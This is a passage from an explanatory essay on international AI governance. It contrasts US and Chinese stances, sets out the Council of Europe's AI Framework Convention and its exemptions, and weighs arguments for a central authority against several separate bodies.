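American policy has favoured agreements between companies and their own government. In September 2025 a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The voluntary accord of September 2026 fits that position because it gives no foreign body a say. The United States does use international controls that it can set alone, such as those on chips.

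China has spoken more warmly of international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A body meant to spread access to AI would suit China, which is short of advanced chips and wants customers for its models, but China would not necessarily let it inspect Chinese laboratories.

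The two governments are therefore offering different things under similar names. They may still agree on narrow points, such as warning each other about an out-of-control AI agent, because neither gains from the other's accident. Such an agreement would need no certificates or penalties.

### The AI treaty that already exists

The Council of Europe, which produced the Oviedo Convention, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and give people a way to complain. Countries outside Europe can join. The United States, Canada, Japan, Britain and the European Union have signed, but China has not.

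The treaty's exemptions exclude much of what worries people about frontier AI. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law. Research and development are exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is debatable whether that exception would have covered OpenAI's July tests. Each state may also either apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by "other appropriate measures".

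The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025. The Council's chart of ratifications shows whether it has since become binding. Once in force, it will rely on reports to a conference of the parties and on national oversight, with no inspectors or fines. It attracted a wide range of signatories partly because it would require little change from them.

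### One authority or several

The treaty illustrates what Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, call the dilemma of breadth and depth. It is hard for an agreement to have both many members and strict rules. Negotiators kept the Paris climate agreement's legal obligations light so that the American president could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

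A central authority can settle conflicts between rules, and small countries can send it one delegation instead of sending ten to separate bodies. Separate bodies sometimes work against each other. For example, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons for years, although these gases contribute strongly to global warming. A company could exploit similar gaps in AI governance by taking each question to whichever forum has the weakest requirements. When there are many bodies, large companies and rich states also find it easiest to attend every meeting.

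But central bodies are slow to build. Negotiators spent three years on the Kyoto climate protocol, which then took eight more to enter into force. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, it may discredit better proposals or stand in their way. Cihon and colleagues describe a badly designed central body as "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also warn that the obstacle may be politics rather than structure. At the G7 in 2019, the United States blocked a proposed international AI panel that would have had far less power than the IAIO.

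These arguments are strongest against a world authority that licenses models, because it would need the most power and the agreement of the states least willing to give it. They are weaker against a shared incident register, whose data would be incomplete but still useful if some states did not join. Certification falls between the two. A group of willing countries could start it among themselves, provided their combined market is large enough for outsiders to want access.

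Cihon and colleagues suggest building in ways to adapt, such as separate modules that states can join one at a time, regular renegotiation, and clauses that make powers expire. Modules would let China or the United States accept incident warnings but refuse inspections. Expiry clauses keep members from getting stuck with a bad institution, but they let a powerful state that dislikes a good one wait for its mandate to run out.
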